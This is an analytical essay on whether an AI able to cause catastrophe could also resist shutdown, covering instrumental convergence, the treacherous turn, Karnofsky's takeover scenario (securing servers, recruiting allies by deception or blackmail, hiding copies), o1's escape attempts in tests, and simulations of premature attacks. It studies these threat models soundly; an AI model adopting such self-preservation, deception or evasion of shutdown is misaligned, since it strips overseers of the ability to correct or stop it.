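# Does the ability to cause a catastrophe imply the ability to resist shutdown?

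## The claim and the two abilities it compares

An operator can shut down an AI system by ending the program, cutting off its access to computers, or deleting the files that hold the trained model. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) describes "Can't we just switch it off?" as a common reply to people who fear dangerous AI. One rejoinder is that a system competent enough to cause a catastrophe would also be competent enough to prevent its own shutdown. Defenders of this view usually argue that both tasks draw on general competence, since the planning, deception and technical skill needed to cause a catastrophe would also help a system keep running. Critics answer that AI systems may be able to cause a catastrophe long before they can survive a determined response. Their examples are narrow systems, which are very capable in one domain and have little ability outside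 it, and brittle agents, which have broad abilities but fail badly in some situations, for instance by misjudging their own strength.

Destructive capability is a system's ability to cause a catastrophe, alone or through people who use it. The ability to resist shutdown is the ability to keep operating while people try to stop the system. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk, treats acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and resisting correction as a single cluster of dangerous behaviour. The dispute is about whether great destructive power has to come with these behaviours.

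### Three readings of the claim

People who make the claim often run together an implication, a prediction about timing, and a statement about what a catastrophe requires.

Read as an implication, the claim is that any system able to cause a catastrophe can also resist shutdown. One counterexample is enough to refute this, such as a program that designs a weapon for a human user but that a technician can stop by closing a window. A defender may answer that the user caused the catastrophe and the program only helped, and may restrict the claim to systems that act alone. That restriction is fair, but it excludes one of the main ways people expect AI to do harm.

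The claim can be read as being about order of arrival across the whole field. On this reading, as AI improves, some system will be able to resist shutdown no later than the first system gains destructive capability. Refuting this would require showing a period, however short, in which some system had destructive capability and no system could resist shutdown. The weapon-design program does not refute it, because a different system might have learned to resist shutdown a year earlier.

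The claim can be read as a requirement that a system hold off suppression for as long as it takes to complete a catastrophe. Suppression means everything humans do to find, isolate and stop a system acting outside their control. The requirement does not hold if a catastrophe could finish before anyone responds, or continue without the system.

The readings are logically connected, though less closely than the debate tends to assume. If the implication is true, the order of arrival follows, because the first system able to cause a catastrophe would also be able to resist shutdown. But the order of arrival does not establish the implication. If every route to catastrophe required resisting shutdown along the way, a limited version of the implication would follow. A system able to cause a catastrophe could then resist whatever opposition people mounted while it was doing so. That might only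 mean resisting a few confused operators for an afternoon, which is much easier than resisting governments for a year.

None of this is easy to test, because nobody can let a system cause a catastrophe to find out whether it could. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and found none with high external validity, meaning good grounds to expect the result to hold in real use. It argues that responsible researchers may never be able to reach that standard for the most dangerous properties. Any counterexample to the implication will therefore probably be inferred from tests of component abilities, and a defender of the claim will be able to dispute that inference.

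### How large a catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" covers events of very different size, and the claim is much more plausible for some than for others.

A legal threshold marks the lower scale, mass harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is not high for a disaster, since one airliner crash can exceed it. The act's full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy kept by the policy archive AGORA, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the same figures in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act,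 takes effect in January 2027, and its final version aligns some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore includes catastrophes in which the model does not evade anyone's control. A statute is not evidence about what AI systems can do, but anyone who accepts this definition, including the part on weapons assistance, will find it hard to defend the claim that the ability to cause a catastrophe of this scale implies the ability to resist shutdown.

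The upper scale is human extinction or permanent loss of control. Bales and his co-authors are referring to this scale when they write of globally devastating harm and of threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. The definition includes no condition about shutdown.

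Other definitions do include one, which can make the claim true by wording alone. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If people have permanently lost control of a running system, they cannot, by definition, switch it off, but that doesn't show whether the claim holds for extinction by other means or for mass harm.

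*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, places loss-of-control scenarios on two axes: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt. The team drew 40 scenarios from 130 works and plotted the 12 that were concrete enough. They acknowledge that, for lack of data on persistence, they used the same estimate of economic cost for both axes. Each scenario therefore scores equally on both by construction, so the plot can't test whether great harm and resistance to interruption go together, though the distinction between them is still useful.

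### Resistance to whom

No system resists shutdown in the abstract. It resists particular people, who have particular tools and a certain amount of determination, so any statement about this ability needs a stated level of opposition. Five levels will do:

1. A casual check. Someone glances at a log and would end the program if it looked odd.
2. Routine monitoring. Staff and automatic tools watch for misbehaviour in the normal course of work, with no particular suspicion of this system.
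3. An active investigation. People believe that something is wrong and go looking for it.
4. A company's all-out effort. The developer gives the search top priority and accepts the cost of halting its own services.
5. A worldwide effort. Governments, cloud providers and network operators act together and accept heavy losses, such as disconnecting whole data centres.

At the lower levels, a system mostly needs to go unnoticed. At the higher levels, it must hide from people searching for it or run in places they cannot reach. The same system can therefore be able to resist shutdown at one level but not at another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission), but could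 not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise treats control by coordinated groups and control by humanity as separate subjects.

Opposition also rises with the damage. An agent that quietly uses someone else's computers may face only routine monitoring for months, but if people trace fifty deaths to it, they will try much harder to stop it. A slow catastrophe therefore provokes the highest levels of opposition while it is still under way, whereas a quick one may be over before people have gone beyond casual checks.

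### The response-time condition

That difference can be put as a simple inequality. Let *H* be the time the harm takes from start to completion, *D* the time until people detect it, and *S* the further time they need to stop the system. The response time is *D* + *S*. The system completes the harm if

*H* < *D* + *S*,

or if it sets the harm going within the response time and the harm then continues after the system is off. The second possibility matches a distinction that Stix and colleagues draw within persistence, between the difficulty of preventing the system's further actions and the difficulty of interrupting the process it has already begun. People may still halt such a process, as they might halt an epidemic with a vaccine, but the off switch plays no part in it.

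In an invented case, an AI agent with access to a power company's control software starts wrecking one substation every 30 minutes, causing $50 million in damage each time. It would pass California's $1 billion threshold with the 21st substation, after 10.5 hours. In the base case, engineers notice after 4 hours and need 3 more hours to cut the agent off.

| Case | Time per substation | Detection + stopping | Substations lost | Damage |
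|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 30 min | 4 h + 3 h | 14 | $0.7 billion |
| Engineers notice late | 30 min | 9 h + 3 h | 24 | $1.2 billion |
| Agent works faster | 15 min | 4 h + 3 h | 28 | $1.4 billion |
| Agent locks engineers out for 5 hours | 30 min | 4 h + 8 h | 24 | $1.2 billion |

The agent resists shutdown only in the last row. In the late-detection and extra-speed cases, the engineers' attempt to stop the agent goes just as it did in the base case, yet late detection causes exactly as much damage as the lockout, and extra speed causes more. If the agent instead left a script on the control computers that kept wrecking substations at the same rate, the total would still pass $1 billion even if the engineers cut off the agent at hour seven, unless they also found the script.

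If the target were 4,000 substations, an agent working at the original pace would need 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. People would notice a country losing its electricity, so for most of that time the agent would have to survive something close to a worldwide effort to shut it down. We can't tell from invented numbers which of these cases resembles the real world, but they illustrate how the need to resist shutdown depends on the kind of harm. That need is weak for harms that take hours and strong for long harms that require the system at every step, as many stories of extinction or takeover do. An engineered pandemic is an exception because it would be very large and possibly slow, but could spread with no AI system running.

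### Ability and willingness

Willingness to resist shutdown is a tendency to interfere with being switched off, whatever the chance of success. It is easily mistaken for the ability to resist, and much of the publicity about shutdown concerns willingness. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 model showed some willingness in tests by Apollo Research, which reported that o1 sometimes tried to escape when it appeared to face shutdown. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that this happened in a small percentage of cases, after strong prompting to achieve a goal at all costs, and that the tests did not show that o1 could have succeeded. A system could also be able to defeat its operators but never try.

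Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". They rated the evidence for autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and run elsewhere, "speculative", because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. These labels grade the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities, and the models they are based on are now more than a year old. Still, showing that a model tries to avoid shutdown does not show that it can.

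Willingness to resist still matters, because an agent that tries to resist but cannot may give people a warning shot, a failed or limited harmful act that alerts them to a greater danger.

### What depends on the answer

If the claim holds, people could no longer stop a system by the time it could cause a catastrophe. Their only defence would be the choices they had made beforehand about which systems to build, how to train them, and what access to give them. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the "kill switches" leading companies have promised to build would therefore be obsolete against models that can competently evade shutdown.

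If the claim fails, detection and response also matter, and it becomes worth spending money to shorten *D* and *S*. SB 53 has a modest version of this in its reporting deadlines. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those deadlines could help against a harm that unfolds over weeks, but in the substation example the damage would pass $1 billion well before even the 24-hour deadline.

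However, the case for prevention does not depend on the claim. Bengio argues that once a recipe for a rogue AI is generally accessible, one or a few genocidal people could build one, and he wants policies to prevent this. Uuk and his co-authors call monitoring after deployment necessary but insufficient, because people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents or recover from them.

A system that anyone could switch off in a minute, but that caused a catastrophe in forty minutes while nobody was watching, would be a counterexample to the claim. Yet the off switch would not have helped. Being able to shut a system down helps only if people can notice the harm and reach the switch while the harm still depends on the system running.

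## The theoretical case that the two abilities come together

Most theorists who expect destructive capability and the ability to resist shutdown to arrive together have in mind an AI system that takes over the world against human opposition. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about two paths to catastrophe: humans turning extremely powerful AI into a weapon, and humans losing control of it. The theoretical case grew out of the worry about losing control, and applying it to AI used as a weapon requires further assumptions.

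Its pieces lie scattered over nearly twenty years of writing. Put together, they make this argument:

1. A catastrophe on the largest scale requires a system to plan, deceive people and gather resources while people work against it.
2. The skills this takes are general ones, and they serve equally well for evading suppression.
3. A system that foresees a shutdown has reason to deal with that danger first, and to behave well until it can.

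Conclusion: by the time a system tries to cause such a catastrophe, people can no longer switch it off.

The premise about foresight concerns willingness to resist shutdown, while the premises about skills concern the ability to do so. The same texts often contain arguments for both, which makes them easy to confuse, so it helps to consider willingness separately first.

### The motive for staying on

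In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. A system can have a reason to protect itself even without a survival instinct. Suppose a system always takes the action that it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it predicts that its destruction would result in fewer paperclips, it has an incentive to prevent that destruction.

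The argument applies to goals other than making paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the general version, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Bales and colleagues illustrate it with a system built to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or buy computers. MIRI, a research institute that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, applies the thesis to shutdown in *The Problem*. It argues that a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, so shutdown is an obstacle, just as a wall is an obstacle to a system that moves a ball up a hill.

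Bales and his co-authors survey critics of the thesis. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow concludes that some of the proposed subgoals are plausibly convergent and others are not, though his negative results assume that a system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Peter Salib argues against counting self-improvement as a convergent subgoal, since a system may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. Ben Goertzel's objection seems the most relevant to shutdown. He argues that what matters is whether self-preservation serves the goals that future systems actually have, and that human intentions and training methods will constrain those goals. Eric Drexler goes further and argues that people can build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind.

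Even if all these critics are wrong, the thesis would show only that a wide range of systems have a reason to avoid shutdown, which is little evidence that they are able to avoid it.

### Waiting until resistance would work

Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn connects the motive with the ability more closely. In this scenario, a system cooperates while it is too weak to win and turns on people only once it is strong enough. MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary, one that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, to "make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively". MIRI considers this strategy obvious enough that even relatively unintelligent humans can usually manage it.

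A simple inequality shows when waiting pays. Let *q* be the probability that people will switch the system off even if it keeps behaving well, and let *p* be the probability that it would succeed if it resisted now. Assume that it achieves its goal only if it stays in operation. Good behaviour then gives it a chance of 1 − *q*, and open resistance gives it a chance of *p*, so it does better to resist only when

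*p* > 1 − *q*.

If a well-behaved system faces a 5% risk of shutdown, it should wait until its chance of winning exceeds 95%. If good behaviour also earns it more access and computing power, that chance rises while it waits. People would therefore see no hostility until the system was very likely to win, and any system that attacked would also be able to resist shutdown.

This is a strong argument for a link, but it holds only if *q* is low. If there is a 98% chance that people will replace the system next month, then even a 3% chance of success is reason enough to act now. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about a system that expects to be deleted and wants to preserve itself. The link also depends on the system estimating *p* correctly and being able to keep hiding its intentions while it waits.

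MIRI grants that the first systems to plot against their evaluators are relatively bad at it. It cites a 2024 experiment by Anthropic in which a model with secret instructions calculated when to lie to its evaluators, and did so incompetently. MIRI worries that observers will conclude from such clumsy attempts that all such behaviour is harmless, which may well be wrong about later systems. But a period of clumsy deception would count against the claim that the two abilities come together if some of the clumsy systems were also destructive.

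Another difficulty with the treacherous turn is that good behaviour is as consistent with it as with a harmless system. A long record without incidents can therefore neither refute nor support the theory. Failed attempts are more informative, because a competent schemer would have avoided them.

### How a program could secure its own servers

None of this explains how a program that runs on other people's machines would stop them from shutting it down. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a detailed answer in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He sets aside why AI systems would want to overthrow humanity, assumes that they do and that they coordinate, and asks whether they could succeed.

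Bostrom imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers", far beyond humans at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons research. Karnofsky argues that roughly human ability would be enough, because so many copies could run at once. He assumes that training the first system that can do anything a human can do remotely takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The operations used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces.

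Karnofsky concedes that if the AI systems' plot became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. The AI systems in his scenario therefore begin by acquiring a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers safely. They might recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises, and have these allies rent machines in their own names. They might also exploit security holes in a company's computers and make their activity look like ordinary work. They build up weapons and attack only after they can resist shutdown. This order fits the general argument.

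The scenario assumes that every copy can do anything a remote worker can do, so it isn't evidence about whether the first dangerous system will have such a full set of skills. Even within the scenario, there is a stage when the AI systems are already as competent as they will be later but have no headquarters. Hundreds of millions of scientists and engineers could presumably do terrible damage at that stage, if they were prepared to lose everything in the response. They hold back because they have a better plan. The treacherous turn can therefore explain why systems would choose not to attack while people could still stop them, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to attack.

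The difference between the two stages is the systems' position: which machines they run on, who is helping them, and what they control. Competence helps them improve that position, but this takes time, and humans might interrupt it.

Karnofsky also describes how destructive power could itself protect a system. A headquarters could develop enough destructive potential that humans would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. This is the most direct connection between the two abilities in the theoretical writing, since one produces the other. But deterrence works only if people know about the threat and believe it, so the system has to give up some of its secrecy. The threat must also survive a sudden shutdown. If a program could black out a city only while it was running, shutting it down would end the threat.

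### When catastrophe means takeover

Karnofsky writes about a defeat in which AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discusses a catastrophe of similar scale in his essay *AGI Ruin*. According to *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, he counts an AI as aligned if it does not cause an existential catastrophe, a far lower standard than perfect obedience.

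For an AI takeover, the claim is nearly true by definition, as it is for permanent loss of control. If a takeover means that an AI system holds power over humanity that people cannot take back, any system able to complete one must be able to resist shutdown by the end of it.

But the definition covers only the end of the process. People might be able to stop a system on Monday but not on Friday. To make a substantive claim, a defender has to add that the system becomes unstoppable before people notice anything that would make them stop it.

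Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people start fighting quite suddenly when they see a chance of success. MIRI adds that a clear warning may not produce the political will to halt development everywhere, and that shutting AI services down will become more costly as the economy comes to depend on them. These worries are reasonable, but governments have also crushed many uprisings that began suddenly, so the comparison with revolutions doesn't show how often a late response would be too late.

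### Extinction without a takeover

In principle, an AI could cause human extinction without first taking over. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined more direct routes in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

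The team judged that even a nuclear war using all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild. For disease, Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but an AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The climate route relied on industrial gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

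The study lists four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) gives them as follows:

- the objective to cause human extinction;
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, such as weapons controls or chemical plants;
- the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers";
- the ability to persuade or deceive humans into taking actions, and to avoid detection.

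Vermeer writes that the AI would have to hide its actions long enough to succeed and operate without human support, because full extinction would require follow-up actions after society had begun to collapse. If any of the four requirements were unmet, the attempt would fail.

RAND's item about maintainers concerns whether a system could keep running once the people who maintain its power station and cooling system were dead. That is a different ability from resisting shutdown. A system might escape every pursuer and still stop when the electricity failed, while another might run for decades on automated power in a bunker that an army could capture in a morning. Of the four requirements, avoiding detection is closer to resisting shutdown, but it only works against opponents who do not yet know what is happening.

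Even so, the study supports a limited version of the claim. In the pathogen scenario, the AI has to keep acting throughout the collapse, when at least some survivors would have strong reason to destroy it. An AI that managed this would have resisted shutdown by the remaining opposition, which might be much weaker than a worldwide effort by an intact civilisation.

The gas scenario is harder to fit to this argument. The Sociable's account lists three minimum capabilities for it: organising chemical production on a large scale, concealing it, and having the objective. It leaves out surviving without human maintainers, which the RAND study's general list includes as a requirement for every scenario. The gases persist for hundreds or thousands of years, so once enough of them were in the air, switching the AI off would not cool the planet. Until then, the AI would need to conceal a huge industrial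 programme, and RAND found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing the scenario.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objects that RAND gave no reason why a much smarter system would limit itself to three methods. The objection is fair, and it affects the list of required capabilities as much as the conclusion, since an unknown method might need fewer capabilities or different ones.

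The Observatory's main objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that took control in the same way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It would therefore need much less capability to take control than to kill everyone directly.

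The comparison supports the claim more than the Observatory mentions. The Dutch surrendered because they could not stop the next air raid, and they would have had no reason to if they could have grounded the German air force by throwing a switch. An AI that ruled by threats would likewise need to stop people from shutting it down. However, such an AI would have taken over, and the definition of takeover already includes resistance to shutdown.

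### Mass harm and the gaps in the argument

For harm on the scale of California's legal threshold, the argument cannot rely on the definition. MIRI does not really try to defend the argument at this scale. It recommends that governments build an "off switch" for frontier AI development, partly because the switch would also help with "more limited AI mishaps", such as a wave of misinformation from bots during a health emergency. That reason would make little sense if every harmful system could defeat its off switch.

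One gap in the argument is that skills may not improve together. Bales and his co-authors point out that the case for power-seeking AI depends on systems being highly capable at various tasks that are useful for gaining power, not on a single quantity called general intelligence. This makes the case easier to defend against people who doubt that intelligence is one thing, but separate skills can develop in any order. MIRI says that weak AI systems should show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". A system could, for example, be superhuman at chemistry but very bad at hiding.

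The best reply is that sufficiently general systems would lack such gaps. According to MIRI's account of long tasks, a plan that takes months will run into obstacles that nobody foresaw, so a system that reliably completes such plans must be good at anticipating obstacles and working around them. An attempt to shut the system down is another obstacle. If a system can get a weapons project past failed experiments, suspicious suppliers and a customs inspection, it would be surprising if it could do nothing about an administrator trying to shut it down.

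This reply is persuasive for systems that carry out long projects by themselves. It doesn't cover a system that supplies one difficult step while a human does the rest, or one whose harmful act takes an afternoon. It may also be circular. If "sufficiently general" means "without any important gaps", the reply is true but leaves open whether the first destructive systems will be general in that sense.

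Even an AI that was equally good at every skill might be able to cause a catastrophe but not resist shutdown, because the two tasks may differ in difficulty. In an invented example where each skill is scored from 0 to 100, killing thousands of people requires a weapons score of 60. Escaping routine monitoring requires an evasion score of 50, and surviving a company's all-out effort to shut the AI down requires 75.

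| System | Weapons score | Evasion score | Can kill thousands | Escapes routine monitoring | Survives a company's all-out effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 80 | 40 | Yes | No | No |
| Balanced, moderate | 65 | 65 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Balanced, strong | 80 | 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If generality removed every gap between skills, the uneven system would disappear from the table, but the moderate one would remain. It could kill thousands of people even though its developer could shut it down. To rule it out, a defender must show that causing the harm is at least as difficult as surviving the response. That is plausible for a takeover, because a takeover requires surviving the response. For mass harm, it needs separate evidence, and the answer will vary with the weapon and the level of opposition.

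Another gap is that an agent may not need to survive its own act. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, a system has a reason to stay on because it has more work to do. But a system whose goal is to wreck a particular dam has no more work once the dam has burst. MIRI would presumably answer that a goal-directed system treats anything that might interfere with its future pursuit of the goal as a threat, and that most goals leave something to protect or improve afterwards. Even if so, a system that would prefer to survive can do the damage and then fail to prevent its shutdown, much as some human attackers hope to escape but fail.

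Destructive tools built by other people create a third gap. Firing a nuclear weapon doesn't require the skill to invent one, and Karnofsky expects that AI systems may come to operate military drones and aircraft because people find this useful. Bales and colleagues mention that humans might voluntarily give AI significant power. A system with ordinary abilities could then do enormous harm through a fault or a bad instruction.

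Defenders have two replies. The first is that people guard their most dangerous equipment, so a system that has to steal access to it needs much of the same cunning that it would need to evade suppression. This reply doesn't apply to a system whose owners gave it access. The second is that if an army or a power grid relies on a system, its operators may hesitate to switch it off even when they suspect a fault, so the system stays on without any skill at resisting. Such dependence could delay the response considerably, but it would delay people less once they had seen the damage and decided to accept the consequences of shutting the system down.

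### Attack, defence and hiding

A supporter of the claim might still argue that suppression would fail because the attacker has the advantage. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broad abilities at or above the human level) would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from out-of-control ones. Attack may be easier than defence, humans may not trust the well-behaved systems enough to let them act freely, and the defenders may lack resources. An out-of-control system can also steal, spread lies, and cause blackouts or pandemics, all of which its opponents would be reluctant to do. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would fix the problem.

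If he is right, a rogue AI could do great harm before anyone stopped it, and it might disable the people and machines that would otherwise track it down. This supports the claim that an AI able to cause a catastrophe could also resist shutdown.

But when attacking is easy, mass harm also takes less skill. If one successful intrusion can bring down a power grid, then a fairly mediocre system can do it, including one that could never survive the investigation. Once the investigation begins, the AI has to protect its servers, accounts and copies of itself from the people searching for it. Those people are now the attackers, so an advantage for attackers would help them too.

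The AI's best response to a search is to avoid having anything it must defend. If it has spread copies over many machines, the searchers have to find all of them, while the AI needs only one to survive. This is a serious point in favour of the claim, but it concerns hiding and finding rather than attack and defence. Even if attack easily beats defence, stolen computing power could be easy to trace or almost impossible to trace. Byrnes's argument gives us a reason to expect mass harm to become easier, but much less reason to expect an AI's long-term survival to become easier. Taken alone, it therefore makes a period in which AI is destructive but still stoppable more likely.

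The balance between offence and defence may also change the timing of an attack. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that if defence is easier than offence, building defences makes at least as much sense as attacking first. If neither side can defend itself, waiting is dangerous for both. Humans who suspect a system have reason to switch it off at once, and a system that expects this has reason to attack before it has secured any servers of its own.

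## Models of flawed systems that act too soon

A system might also attack too early because it overestimates its readiness. The treacherous turn, in which a hostile system behaves well until it can win, works only if the system can tell when that is. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), simulates what happens when many systems make this judgement and some make it badly. The title refers to a player in a well-known online game video who charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. titotal calls the simulations illustrative and warns against treating them as serious predictions.

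### A thousand plotters

The first simulation contains a thousand AI systems that secretly plan to defeat humanity. Each must gather resources and knowledge before it attacks, and each estimates how many years it needs to have, say, an 80% chance of winning. The correct answer is ten years. The estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of them lie between 8 and 12. Each system attacks once its estimated time has passed.

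These systems' average estimate is exactly right, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest estimate. Over many runs, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years and never close to ten.

The first attack comes later when there are fewer systems. With ten systems, titotal found that it came most often at about 7.5 years, and still almost never from a system that was ready. With three, it had a decent chance of coming on time. He estimates about the same chance that it came four or more years early, but an exact calculation gives 12.5% for an attack on time and about 7% for one that early.

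In a second simulation, developers release the systems over five years instead of all at the start, and later systems are both more capable and better at forecasting. From the first system to the last, the preparation actually needed falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the systems' estimates falls from three years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came at 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early. The best systems arrived too late to prevent the early ones from attacking.

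### Why the lowest estimate is so low

Each system in the first simulation has about a 0.13% chance of estimating less than four years, which is three standard deviations below the true value. The chance that at least one system makes such a low estimate is 1.3% among ten systems and 74% among a thousand.

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the most extreme of *n* draws from a normal distribution lies from the mean. In standard deviations, the expected distance is approximately

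(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.

For a thousand draws this comes to 3.24. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference, converts such a figure to any other normal distribution by multiplying it by the standard deviation and adding the mean. For the minimum, the distance is subtracted from the mean, so the expected first attack is at 10 − 2 × 3.24 = 3.5 years. This agrees with titotal's 3.8 years, which is the most common value. The average is a little lower because a few runs have very early attacks.

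The double logarithm in the formula grows extremely slowly. Going from three systems to a thousand brings the expected first attack forward by almost five years, but going from a thousand to a million brings it forward by only about three more. The result also depends heavily on the spread of the estimates. If the standard deviation were one year instead of two, the expected first attack would come at 6.8 years. titotal considers a standard deviation of two years generous to the AI systems, because human answers to comparably hard questions vary far more.

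### Errors that the systems share

The simulation also assumes that each system's error is independent, which is doubtful if many of the systems are copies of one model. Copies share the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves. If training causes a model to underestimate the world's police forces, every copy will start with the same error. Copies can still arrive at different estimates, because they work with different information and models usually generate text partly at random, but these differences may be small compared with the shared error.

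Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro suggests that the cause may be overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, or similar architectures.

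This figure is only a rough guide to how hostile systems would behave. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that two models may agree just because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. A surprising event also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are also old models now.

titotal's simulation has no shared error, but it is easy to add. Let every estimate contain one error that all the systems share and another that belongs to the individual system, and keep the total standard deviation at two years. If any two estimates have correlation *r*, the individual error has a standard deviation of 2√(1 − *r*). Only this error can make one system attack before the others, so the expected first attack is at

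10 − 2 × 3.24 × √(1 − *r*) years.

With a correlation of 0.9, the square root is 0.316 and the first attack moves from 3.5 years to about 8.

| Systems | Correlation between estimates | Expected first attack | Chance that the first attack is not premature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8.3 years | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.5 years | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 6.9 years | 4% |
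| 1,000 | 0.9 | 8.0 years | 14% |

On average, a thousand systems with a correlation of 0.9 attack no earlier than four independent systems would. This matters for scenarios like Karnofsky's, where hundreds of millions of copies run at once. Treating those copies as independent would greatly exaggerate how soon the first one attacks.

Even so, the first attack is premature in 86% of cases, and its date becomes harder to predict. The standard deviation of that date rises from 0.7 years with independent errors to 1.9 years, because the shared error can make all the systems too bold or all of them too timid.

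The table also relies on titotal's assumption that the average estimate is correct, but tests of current AI agents suggest that the average would be too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and had agents built on the same models estimate the chances of success. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these agreements were right. When agents reviewed the finished work, those built on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate, while the true rate was 35%. If titotal's systems had a similar bias and estimated on average that they needed seven years instead of ten, every attack in the table would come three years earlier. With a correlation of 0.9, the first would come at about five years.

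### How much harm an early attack would do

None of these simulations includes a variable for damage. They show that attempts may come early, but the harm from an early attempt could range from a few unconvincing blackmail emails to a blackout across a continent.

Which ability comes first depends on how much preparation mass harm requires. Suppose that a system would need ten years of preparation to withstand any attempt to shut it down, but only six to kill thousands of people. A first attack at 3.5 years would fail without great loss of life and serve as a warning shot. A first attack at 8 years would kill thousands before people shut the system down. By delaying the first attack, shared error can therefore turn a warning shot into a catastrophe, which would be a counterexample to the claim that the ability to cause a catastrophe implies the ability to resist shutdown.

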